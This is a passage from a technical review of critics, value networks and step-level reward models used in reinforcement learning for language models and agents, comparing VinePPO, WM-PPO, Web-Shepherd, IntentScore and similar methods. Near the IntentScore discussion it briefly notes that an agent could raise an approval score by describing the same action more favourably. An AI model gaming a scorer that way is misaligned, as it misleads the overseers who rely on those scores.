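These shares apply to a prompt's average score, not to the score of a single response. Converting them to shares of single-score variance means multiplying by the fraction of that variance that lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate this between-prompt fraction at 45% to 65% for eighteen scorers on the HelpSteer dataset, where the figure for human ratings is 26%. Combining the two sets of figures suggests that a linear formula could predict roughly 10% to 38% of the variance in single scores before any response exists, while a perfect predictor of the average would predict 45% to 65%. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different prompts and mostly different scorers.

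A score can be predictable from the prompt even if the reward model did not compute it from the prompt, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, the between-prompt share for two Claude models used as scorers changed by less than 0.06.

The predictable part is also more than an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which would raise all language models' scores equally and so could not help predict which model will do better. Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that the difference between two models' predicted average scores did predict this, about as well as a classifier trained directly on which model's response had won. Sending each prompt to the model with the best predicted score, adjusted for cost, also worked when the reward was only whether a multiple-choice answer was correct.

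*V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts success on mathematics problems from the prompt and a record of how the policy did on 256 other prompts. On new problems, its predictor ranked a problem that the policy usually solved above one that it usually failed about 70% of the time. A conventional critic, trained alongside the policy, did so only 51% to 56% of the time. In an easier test, where the problems could have appeared earlier in training, a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 54% to 69% when given the problem without a solution, so its score carried some information about the problem's difficulty.

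Zhang and colleagues use the predictions to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt during training. A prompt that the policy always solves or always fails has zero reward variance, so its responses contribute nothing to the gradient. They allocated more samples to prompts whose predicted chance of success made a useful signal more likely, which improved results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by about 2% over earlier allocation methods.

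## A value network that could not pick the best next step in mathematics

A prediction made from the prompt alone can't show which part of a response led to success or failure. PPO therefore trains a *value network*, a critic that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) tested value networks on mathematics problems. Their predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the true chances of success. But when the network for the largest model had to choose the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than a random guess for most of its training.

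### What the value network does in PPO

The policy writes a solution, and an automatic checker gives it 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The context is the problem plus the text so far, and an action only adds text. A step's advantage is therefore how much it changes the chance of success, V(x′) − V(x), where x is the text before the step and x′ is that text with the step added.

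The value network is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. It is trained to predict a solution's final reward from every position in that solution. PPO then turns these predictions into advantages using a setting called λ. With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the network's prediction across the step. With λ = 1, it is R − V(x), the final reward minus the network's prediction. Settings in between mix the two.

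The table shows an invented solution that starts with a good idea, then makes a mistake and ends with a wrong answer. The last column uses a value network that always predicts 0.5 instead of the accurate one.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Constant prediction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
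| Mistake | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Final answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With λ = 1, even an accurate network penalises the good idea here, because the solution failed. Over many solutions that contain the same idea, the average is the correct +0.4. Within one solution, the network puts more of the penalty on the mistake. The constant prediction penalises all the steps equally, as do RLOO and the similar method GRPO, which have no value network.

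### Choosing among five next steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues used DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model for mathematics, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. To get a reference value for each partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and calculated the fraction of attempts that reached the right answer. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.03.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then sampled five next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the network gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and vice versa, and its errors grew towards the end of a solution. They suspect that the network memorised the openings, which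 resemble one another, and failed to generalise to the more varied later steps.

VinePPO replaces the value network with *Monte Carlo* estimates, averages over random samples. The policy finishes each partial solution nine times, and the share of correct answers is the estimated value. This is easy with text because the policy can continue from any partial solution it is given, but many interactive environments don't allow a return to an earlier point. These estimates identified the best of the five steps far more often than the network did.

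PPO reached 42.8% accuracy on the MATH test problems, and VinePPO did better. VinePPO took longer per training step (583 seconds against 312), but it matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. With the smaller RhoMath 1.1B, it needed about a third of PPO's time. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, which makes the gain more convincing.

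The VinePPO paper attributes the gain to better value estimates, but some of it may come from a second change. The paper's PPO runs used λ = 1, which worked best for PPO, so the advantage computed for every step included noise from the outcome of one particular solution. VinePPO removed that noise by using the difference between the values before and after a step.

### Accurate predictions, poor choices

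Most steps barely change the chance of success. In one of VinePPO's examples, the problem is to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The policy should solve f(x) = 4 for x, but it starts to compute f(4) instead. That step has an advantage of −0.6, and every other step in the solution has an advantage of zero. In another example, completing the square takes two steps, with advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six steps have advantages of zero.

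A value network can therefore predict success well by estimating how hard the problem is and roughly how well the solution is going. Suppose half of all partial solutions have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. The variance of these chances is 0.16. A network that explains 80% of it has a mean squared error of 0.032, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18. The chances of success after alternative next steps often differ by much less than this, so the network can rank the steps wrongly unless its error is the same for all five.

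A value network with high explained variance is still useful as the baseline V(x) in R − V(x). A good baseline reduces noise in the policy's updates even if it can't rank the next steps. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the chance of success at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The estimates often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions hardly moved or sometimes moved the wrong way. During PPO training, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

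In an example from *TPPO* (2026), the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 when the policy incorrectly wrote that an equation had only one solution. In the same study, further training did not reliably teach critics whether the chance of success was rising or falling.

Critics may respond to an error only once its consequences are visible. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic whose value did not fall at an error that later led to a contradiction. The value rose at steps that verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had produced it. The paper attributes this to the critic learning to predict final success rather than whether the current step is correct. That explanation accounts for the critic's response to the error only if the policy would often have recovered from it, since otherwise the error would also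 have lowered the chance of final success.

### How much the five-step test proves

A value network has no separate input for the action, but like the household agent's critic, it can compare actions by the states they lead to. Here each new state is the text so far with the whole step added, so the test is fair in that respect, although a single step may be a small part of a long input.

Another objection is that no estimator can rank steps that are almost equally good. The success of the nine-sample estimates partly answers this. Their standard error is about 0.17 when the true chance is 0.5, so they could have ranked many steps correctly only if the gaps were often fairly large or the chances were close to 0 or 1, where the estimates are more precise. Ties may also have helped these estimates. If all five steps always lead to success, nine samples give each a value of 1, as the reference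 does, whereas a network's outputs will nearly always differ slightly.

A later test suggests that not every value network performs near chance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard critic with a *generative critic*, a language model that reasons in words about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. The table shows how often each picked the best candidate.

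| Number of candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic was clearly better than guessing, but with eight candidates it missed the best one four times out of five. Standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar prediction errors, while the generative critics' errors fell with size. Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through a network allows too few sequential calculations for some value functions, however large the network is, and that written reasoning allows more.

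The generative critic also needed training on the policy's actual results. GPT-5, given the same instructions and a description of the policy, had an average squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. The value of a partial solution depends on what this particular policy is likely to do next, so a critic can't estimate it from the mathematics alone.

### Better training for value networks

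Other researchers kept the standard value network and changed how they trained it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found two causes of a failure in which the policy's solutions become much shorter and less accurate soon after PPO training begins.

The first cause is that the value network is commonly started from a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished responses and tend to give lower scores to unfinished ones. The predicted value therefore rises as the text grows, whatever the text contains. This makes the early parts of a response look better than they are and favours short responses. Yuan and colleagues corrected this by training the value network on a frozen policy's solutions before PPO began.

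The second cause is using λ below 1 to train the value network. With the usual setting of 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token (a word or part of a word) back from the end, so 100 tokens back it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The paper therefore uses λ = 1 for the value network and keeps 0.95 for the policy.

The corrections raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 5.6% to 41.9%. GRPO reached 35.8%. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added further changes, including a λ for the policy that increases with response length, and reached 60%. DAPO, a strong method without a value network, reached 50%. VAPO scored only 11% without the initial training of the value network.

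These results show that a well-trained value network can be useful, but neither study tested whether it could rank next steps. The two faults they corrected also do not explain VinePPO's result, because Kazemnejad and colleagues already used λ = 1 and had no reward model from which to start the value network, since their rewards came from an answer checker. In experiments by Shan and colleagues, Yuan's method averaged 50.4% over six sets of problems, barely more than GRPO's 50.2%. Training with the generative critic reached 51.9%, using about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO.

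Li and colleagues traced the flat predictions partly to the repetition of one target, the final reward R, at every position. If v₁ to v_T are the predictions at the T positions of a response and v̄ is their average, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so training on that response pushes those predictions closer together. With unlimited data this would do no lasting harm, because continuations from the same point would end in different rewards that average to the true value. In practice, a long partial solution may appear only once in training.

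The remedy applies the loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, with a fourth near the end of very long responses. This raised average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems from PPO's 37.6% to 45.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. With three randomly placed positions, the smaller model reached only 36.6%, so using fewer positions is not enough by itself.

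### Rewarding progress

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can have a related problem. Many of them learn to predict the chance of eventual success after a step, which is the action value Q(x,a). Q includes V(x), the chance of success before the step, so a score based on Q also gives the step credit for the text before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's reward should instead measure *progress*, the change in the chance of success across the step.

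This matters in *beam search*, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but follows a promising start, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker start. Ranking by Q, the chance of success after the step, keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. Setlur and colleagues add progress to Q rather than replacing Q with it, because keeping the partial solution with the highest chance of success can still be right if the search is about to end.

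Subtracting V(x) does not change the ranking of steps from the same partial solution, so it would not have helped the value network in VinePPO's five-step test.

Setlur and colleagues also show that rewarding progress under the current policy adds nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning, which already uses that policy's advantages. They instead measure progress under a different policy, the *prover*. A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails, wherever it starts, can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

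One way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. With four attempts, the prover's probability of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59. The difference that a scorer has to learn is then 0.25 instead of 0.1, which makes it easier to detect. With 32 attempts, the probability rises from 0.97 to nearly 1, and the difference shrinks to about 0.03.

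Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this progress and tested them with Gemma 2 policies of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search using the predicted scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% and made training five to six times more sample-efficient. They report that earlier automatically trained process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

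### Reward models with meaningful scores before the end

A reward model trained on preferences normally learns only from its score at the end of each response, so its scores for unfinished responses mean little. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains *temporally coherent* reward models, whose score at any point should equal the final score to expect from there. If r_k is the score after k tokens and r_K the final score, the method adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

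- the sum of (r_k − r_K)², which moves each score towards the final one;
- the sum of (r_k − r_{k+1})², which moves each score towards the next one.

The later score in each penalty is a fixed target during training, so the penalties do not move the final score to fit the earlier ones. Both penalties have the same form as standard losses for training value networks.

Nikulkov tested whether the models could identify the better of two responses after reading only the first half of each. For a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on full responses barely changed (92.6% to 92.5%). The largest model reached 88.9% on half responses. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number.

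Half a response contains many steps, so this test is much easier than choosing a single next step. The penalties may make that choice harder. The first penalty repeats one target throughout the response, which Li and colleagues identified as a cause of flat predictions. The second discourages any change in the prediction from one token to the next. In Nikulkov's experiments, making the second penalty very strong lowered accuracy on both half and full responses.

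The same model can serve as both reward model and value network in PPO. Sharing the model this way, without training it further as a value network, reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. In a version that trained a small add-on to predict values, a language model judge preferred the resulting chatbot's answers about as often as those of an ordinary PPO chatbot (33.7% versus 34.3% of the time).

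ProcessBench measures how well models find the first error in a mathematical solution, so it comes closer to testing individual steps. A temporally coherent model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on whether final answers were correct, scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier model of the same size with that kind of training. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, but its larger size may explain part of the difference.

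## Critics and step scorers for language agents

Following its critic raised the household agent's success rate from 56.9% to 70.4% in ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a household, even though the critic ranked only 57% of command pairs correctly. By that measure, the critic looks almost as weak as the value network that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested, which did little better than guessing among next steps in mathematics.

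Gao and colleagues explain part of this by sorting the pairs according to the gap between the critic's two values. The critic ordered 53% of pairs correctly in the half with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. Many of its mistakes therefore involved commands that it rated almost equally.

The noise from using only three continuations per command also lowers the measured accuracy. Suppose two commands really succeed 60% and 40% of the time. Their success counts over three continuations will differ in 72% of cases. The worse command will have the higher count in a quarter of those cases, so even a perfect critic would agree with the counts in only about 75% of them.

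Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Ranking two commands in the wrong order does little harm when they are almost equally good, and the critic rarely made a mistake when one command always succeeded and the other never did. An attempt can last 40 steps, so avoiding one ruinous command may matter more than correctly ranking many pairs of similar ones.

The critic might have helped only by recognising the command that finishes the chore. To test this, Gao and colleagues ran an agent that took such a command whenever one was available and otherwise followed the majority of its four samples. This agent succeeded 59.5% of the time, so most of the critic's gain came from valuing intermediate states.

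### What the next state must show

When the agent has no copy of the environment to try commands in, the critic needs a *world model*, which predicts what the agent will observe next. Training the world model on the game raised the success rate from 61.7% to 66.4%.

The trained world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. When Gao and colleagues used the true next observation but deleted newly revealed objects from it, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. The model has no way to determine what is in a closed drawer, but it learned where objects tend to be. Given one place that held the target object and one that did not, it rated the correct place as more likely 81% of the time.

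The comparisons can also improve the policy. Gao and colleagues labelled the preferred command at 8,042 decision points and trained the policy on these labels once, without any reward from the game. The policy's success rate, acting alone, rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on labels from a majority vote over the same samples instead gave 56.9%.

### Training on comparisons that have proved reliable

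Their full method, WM-PPO, adds such comparisons to ordinary PPO training:

1. At each step, the policy samples four actions and executes the first.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and the critic values the resulting state.
3. Each sample receives an extra advantage of z − z̄, where z is 1 if it is the action with the highest value and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of z over the four samples.
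4. The average of the four values becomes an extra training target for the critic's value of the current state.

In one task from ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, the agent had to make orange paint and then focus on it. The bowl held red and yellow paint. Three of the four sampled actions were "mix bowl", and the other was "focus on orange paint", although there was no orange paint yet. The critic valued the predicted result of mixing 0.153 higher than that of focusing, so each mixing sample received +1/4 and the other sample received −3/4, before weighting.

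Steps 3 and 4 use the two parts of the score separately. The average of the four values estimates b(x), the part that all actions in the state share, and the extra advantages depend only on the order of the action parts d(x,a). The size of the gap affects only the weight.

A gate sets that weight from real outcomes. After each main attempt at a training task, the policy returns to three randomly chosen steps, tries a different action at each and plays on to the end. This gives pairs of real outcomes from the same state. The method sorts the pairs into three bins by the gap between the predicted values: the smallest half, the next 30% and the largest 20%. For each bin it calculates the average gain g from following the critic's preference. A pair counts +1 if the preferred action succeeded and the other failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if the outcomes were equal. If the outcomes differ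 in a share p of the pairs and the preference is right in a share q of those, then, leaving ties in value aside,

g = p(2q − 1).

The weight is

w = n/(n + 40) × g/0.05,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where n is the number of pairs that the bin received in the previous four rounds of training. A bin with fewer than 20 pairs gets no weight. Suppose a bin has 100 pairs. If 20% of them have different outcomes and the preference is right in 70% of those, g is 0.08 and the bin gets full weight. If the figures are 10% and 55%, g is 0.01 and the weight is 0.14.

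In one set of ScienceWorld runs, the policy trained with this gate succeeded 54.9% of the time. Giving every comparison full weight lowered this to 44.0%, and using only the largest gaps lowered it to 48.6%. Plain PPO reached 40.5%.

The next table gives success rates averaged over three runs, with the policy acting alone.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar amount of interaction | 63.5% | 39.3% |
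| PPO, more interaction | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Branches, but no comparisons | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Comparisons from a learned action value | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, the best rival method reached 87.2%, and WM-PPO's advantage over PPO was mainly speed. With longer training, PPO with more interaction reached 90.8% and WM-PPO reached 88.7%. The ScienceWorld result is more impressive because the best rival reached 46.5%. WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round as PPO with a similar amount of interaction.

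### How much of this came from the critic

Late in ScienceWorld training, among pairs with the largest gaps and different outcomes, the preferred action had the better outcome 84% of the time. Some of this accuracy came from the world model rather than the critic. Focusing on a wrong object usually ends a ScienceWorld task in failure, and the world model can predict such endings. WM-PPO then replaces the critic's value with 0 for a predicted failure or 1 for a predicted success. The preference was right 95% of the time when the world model predicted that one of the two actions would end the task, but only 62% of the time when it predicted that the task would continue after either action and the preference depended on the critic.

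The critic did give lower values after some mistakes that leave the task running. One task asked the agent to focus on a non-living thing and move it into a box. Focusing on air does not end the attempt, but the agent cannot move air into the box. The critics from three runs valued the state after that choice at 0.03 to 0.34, and the state after going to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. None of 24 real continuations succeeded after focusing on air, compared with 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

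Gao and colleagues got less favourable results from another test, in which they ran every distinct candidate action in 60 ScienceWorld games and continued the game five times from each. Three final critics, including WM-PPO's, ordered only 47% to 54% of the pairs of actions correctly, and did no better on pairs with large gaps. Where the estimated chances of success differed by at least 0.4, the critics' values differed by only 0.02 to 0.10 on average. Some of this is noise, because two actions that each succeed half of the time would show a difference of at least 0.4 over five continuations about a third of the time. Even so, this direct test of action-insensitivity found that the action had little effect on the critics' scores, and that the scores ranked actions in an order close to random.

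That result is surprising because the critic's training included a direct correction for the fault. The critic had to predict each state's average outcome and also match the differences in outcome between states reached from the same branching point.

PPO's own advantages also barely distinguished accepted commands from rejected ones. ScienceWorld rejects commands that it cannot interpret, which wastes a step but seldom decides the outcome. Under plain PPO, 39% of rejected commands received a positive advantage. A randomly chosen accepted command had a higher advantage than a randomly chosen rejected one only 51% of the time.

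### Scoring the action directly

A critic that takes the action as an input needs no world model. Gao and colleagues tested this design by replacing the world model and the critic's comparisons with a network that predicts success from the state and a candidate action (the learned action value in the table above). Among the largest gaps late in training, this network preferred the successful action 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the otherwise identical method with a world model.

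Nearly all of the difference came from pairs that included a focus command, whose effects often appear in the next observation. The two methods were close on the other pairs (58% and 55%). The world model has more to learn from because every step, even in a failed attempt, shows what an action changed, while a learned action value is trained only on final outcomes.

Other researchers have built separate scorers that judge an action before the agent takes it. *IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks clicks and keystrokes for an agent that operates a desktop computer. *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) and *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) do the same for agents that use websites. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores steps in online shopping and text games. Kim and colleagues point out that the timing matters because an agent that books a plane ticket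 eight times and keeps the best attempt may not be able to get the others refunded.

| Scorer | What it receives | What it learns from | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentScore | Screenshot, task, recent steps; the action's description, code, coordinates and stated reason | Correct actions, compared with actions from other steps | 97.5% of pairs, but with wrong actions from neighbouring steps |
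| Best-of-Q | Screenshot, task, history; the action and its reasoning | Success or failure of recorded attempts | 27% on one task, counting steps where the right action was a candidate |
| Web-Shepherd | Web page, task, checklist of subgoals; the action | An expert's action and rejected actions on the same page | Roughly 76% to 97%, choosing among five |
| AgentPRM | Task and history; the action | Estimated chances of success, and how they change between steps | Main results measure task success |

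### Where the wrong actions come from

Web-Shepherd gives the clearest evidence of ranking actions within the same context. Its benchmark, WebRewardBench, pairs each web page with one correct action and four rejected ones. The main measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 point if the correct action is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and so on, down to 1/5 for last. A random order would score 45.7% on average.

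GPT-4o-mini, a general model given only instructions and the text of the page, scored 45% to 48% on the three parts of the benchmark built from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks. This is about as good as ranking the actions at random. It scored 34.4% on the part built from WebArena, another set of web tasks, which is worse than random, though tied scores may partly explain the result. Adding a checklist of subgoals raised its scores to between 60% and 66%.

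The larger version of Web-Shepherd, with 8 billion parameters, scored 88% to 98%. These scores limit how often its first choice could have been right. On the WebArena part, where it scored 97.8%, its first choice was right 95.6% of the time if it ranked the correct action second whenever it missed, and 97.3% of the time if it ranked the correct action last. The same reasoning gives a range of 76% to 85% for its weakest part.

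Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd to write feedback on an action and then judge each subgoal as complete, in progress or not complete. The score is the probability that a subgoal is complete plus half the probability that it is in progress, averaged over subgoals. For the training data, human experts supplied the correct actions and AI policies supplied the rejected ones. A scorer could learn to recognise actions that look human, which would also help on the benchmark if the rejected actions there came from AI policies too. Some rejected actions may be valid, since typing into a search box and clicking on it first can both be reasonable. The researchers used rules to filter out many such cases.

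IntentScore reaches a similar 97.5%, but on an easier test. The wrong action in each pair comes from the step immediately before or after the current one. Neighbouring steps have nearly identical screens, so the test isn't trivial, but the wrong action was meant for a different step, and its stated reason may describe something the agent has already done. In a second test, the wrong actions were real mistakes from other steps of the same task, and accuracy was 99.7%.

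When the agent is working, by contrast, every candidate responds to the current screen. The gap between the best two candidates' scores then averaged only 0.118, compared with 0.373 between the two scores in the neighbouring-step test. The smaller gap is not necessarily a fault, because two good candidates should score about the same.

The Best-of-Q figure comes from a single task, finding flights from Chicago to London, which the agent always failed. Biré and colleagues treated a stronger agent's actions as correct. The correct action was missing from the three candidates in about half of the steps. The scorer picked it in 13.6% of steps and missed it in 36.2%, so it chose correctly in 27% of the steps where the correct action was available. A random choice among three distinct candidates would be correct 33% of the time. Biré and colleagues emphasise the missing candidates as the main bottleneck,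 but the scorer did not help on this task either. The task was deliberately difficult, and other ways of finding the flights may have been just as good.

### What a gain in task success proves

A scorer that ignores the action gives every candidate the same score, so the choice is made at random or by the agent's default. If a scorer beats both random choice and the default, its scores must depend on the action in a useful way. Biré and colleagues ran the controls for this comparison on an updated set of 590 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites.

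| Model proposing the actions | Single action | Random choice of three | Best-of-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |

The scorer was useful on average, despite its failure on the flight task. It is a small network of about 11 million parameters that takes separate numerical summaries of the state, the task and the action as input. Training on recorded attempts moves its action value Q(x,a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A second network learns this state value, V(x), from the action values in the recordings, with a heavier penalty for underestimates than for overestimates. V(x) is therefore weighted towards the better recorded actions, and training never requires a value for an action that isn't in the recordings.

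The gains don't show whether the scorer matches actions to states. Some of the gains could come from preferences that apply in almost every state, such as avoiding a needless page refresh. Biré and colleagues noticed that longer lists of candidates often contained such filler actions, and raising the number of candidates from three to eight did not improve success. When GPT-4.1, a large general model, replaced the scorer and chose among Qwen2.5-VL-7B's candidates, success was 54.3%, within the margin of error of Best-of-Q's 55.7%.

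IntentScore raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld, a set of 361 computer tasks, from 45.2% to 52.1%. Choosing randomly among the three candidate actions at each step gave 44.2%, and letting the agent's own language model choose gave 45.8%. The improvement is about 25 tasks, a little under two standard errors if one treats the two results as independent. All three candidates were identical in a third of the steps, which limited the scorer's effect.

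GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 34.55% of WebArena-lite tasks when Web-Shepherd scored its actions, 10.9 points more than when it scored them itself. This fits Web-Shepherd's better ranking on the benchmark.

AgentPRM's results are harder to interpret. Xi and colleagues train it with two losses. One fits the score of each step to an estimate of Q(x,a), and the other fits the change in score from one step to the next. In a deterministic environment with a reward only at the end, this change is the advantage of the current action. Anything that raises all the scores in one attempt equally, such as an easy task, cancels in the second loss. But that loss compares consecutive actions, and neither loss compares alternative actions in the same state.

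Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM with beam search, keeping eight partial attempts at each step and using a 3-billion-parameter model as the policy. AgentPRM reached 76.0% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, while a scorer that estimated only the chance of success reached 54.5%. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%, but on BabyAI, a navigation game, they were almost equal (89.8% and 89.1%). Beam search compares steps from different partial attempts, so a scorer can help by giving higher scores to attempts that are going well, even if it cannot rank the actions within one attempt.

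More search can also make a poor scorer more harmful. With a smaller policy and an outcome reward model as the scorer, the success rate on WebShop fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened from two attempts to eight.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses the name AgentPRM for a different method, which estimates each step's value by continuing the task from that step. Agents with 3 billion parameters trained with this method or a related one outperformed GPT-4o baselines on ALFWorld, a result that again measures task success.

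### The action or its description

IntentScore reports the most detailed tests of what information a scorer uses from the action. Its scorer turns the context and the action into separate vectors of 384 numbers, both scaled to length 1, and the score depends on how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The first part of training teaches the scorer to match each screen with its own action among the 1,024 in a batch, and the second teaches it to score a correct action above a wrong one by a margin.

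With the first part alone, the model learned which actions were relevant to a screen but little about which were correct. Over the whole dataset, correct actions scored on average only 0.005 higher than incorrect ones. Adding the second part widened the gap to 0.046. The version trained with only the first part reached 48.0% on OSWorld, about halfway between the default agent and the full model.

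Chen and colleagues also removed inputs from an early version that ranked 86.6% of the neighbouring-step pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 83.3% without the code that the action would run, and to 78.6% without the stated reason and the agent's reflection on its previous action. Putting the reason on the action side of a later version raised accuracy from 90.2% to 94.9%, the largest gain from any single change.

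The scorer therefore relies more on the agent's description of an action than on the code. This helps when the description is accurate. In one example, three candidates clicked at slightly different places on the same line of a document, each with its own description of where the cursor should go, and scored 0.472, 0.549 and 0.618. Swapping the descriptions while keeping the clicks fixed would show whether the scores depended on the descriptions or the clicks. The difference matters more if scores are used to approve actions, because an agent could then raise its score by describing the same action better.

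In an earlier design, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to label actions correct or incorrect. They found that it was context-insensitive, since its output depended almost entirely on the style of the text instead of on whether the action matched the screen. The classifier appeared to work well when steps from the same task were in both the training and test data, but on new tasks it scored the correct action higher in only 7.3% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so a result this far below 50% may mean that many of the scores were equal.

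## Why the action drops out, and training that restores it

Chen and colleagues replaced a classifier trained on a correct-or-incorrect label for each action with IntentScore, which learned from comparisons between actions. Changing the loss is a common remedy for a scorer that ignores part of its input, but the loss is only one of three possible causes. The other two are that the training data may contain only one action for each context, and that the action may affect the outcome so little that learning its effect barely improves the model.

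### Why pointwise training favours the context

Pointwise training usually minimises the squared difference between the score and a recorded outcome y. The expected outcome is Q(x,a) = V(x) + A(x,a). Let V(x) be the average over the actions in the training data, so that A averages to zero in every context, and split the score r(x,a) = b(x) + d(x,a) in the same way. The average squared error is then

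average of (y − r)² = noise + average of (V − b)² + average of (A − d)²,

where the noise is the variation in outcomes that neither the context nor the action predicts. There is no term that mixes the errors in b and d, because V − b is the same for every action in a context while A − d averages to zero there.

A model trained pointwise can still learn the action's effect, since the lowest possible error requires d = A. But learning it reduces the error only slightly when outcomes vary much more between contexts than between actions. In the opening example of easy, even and hard chores, with outcomes of 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.250. Predicting each chore's average lowers this to 0.143, and predicting each action's true chance of success lowers it only to 0.141. With limited data, a network can easily add more error by fitting noise than this last step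 removes.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the same problem for cross-entropy, the usual pointwise loss for outcomes of 0 or 1. In their value model, V₀, the policy's record on other problems is the context, and the new problem takes the place of the action. They split the information that the two inputs carry about the outcome:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C),

where Y is the outcome, C the context and X the item that the model judges. They call the first term on the right the context shortcut. The second is what X adds once the model has the context. For the three chores, the context carries 0.354 bits about the outcome and the action adds 0.016 bits.

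Zhang and colleagues prove that if success rates differ between contexts, a model can lower its cross-entropy by learning only those rates. They do not prove that training stops at this shortcut. They argue, without proof, that gradient descent learns the shortcut first because it is the simpler pattern.

### What pairwise training leaves open

When both actions come from the same context, pairwise training depends only on

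r(x,a) − r(x,a′) = d(x,a) − d(x,a′).

The context part b(x) cancels, so a scorer with no action part has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, on every pair, however well its b(x) predicts success. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding any function of the context to the scores also leaves the gradient of this loss unchanged.

Training therefore leaves b(x) undetermined, but which response is better can still depend on the context. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the ideal response is more concise for a summary than for creative writing. A model of the form b(x) + g(a) cannot represent this dependence on context.

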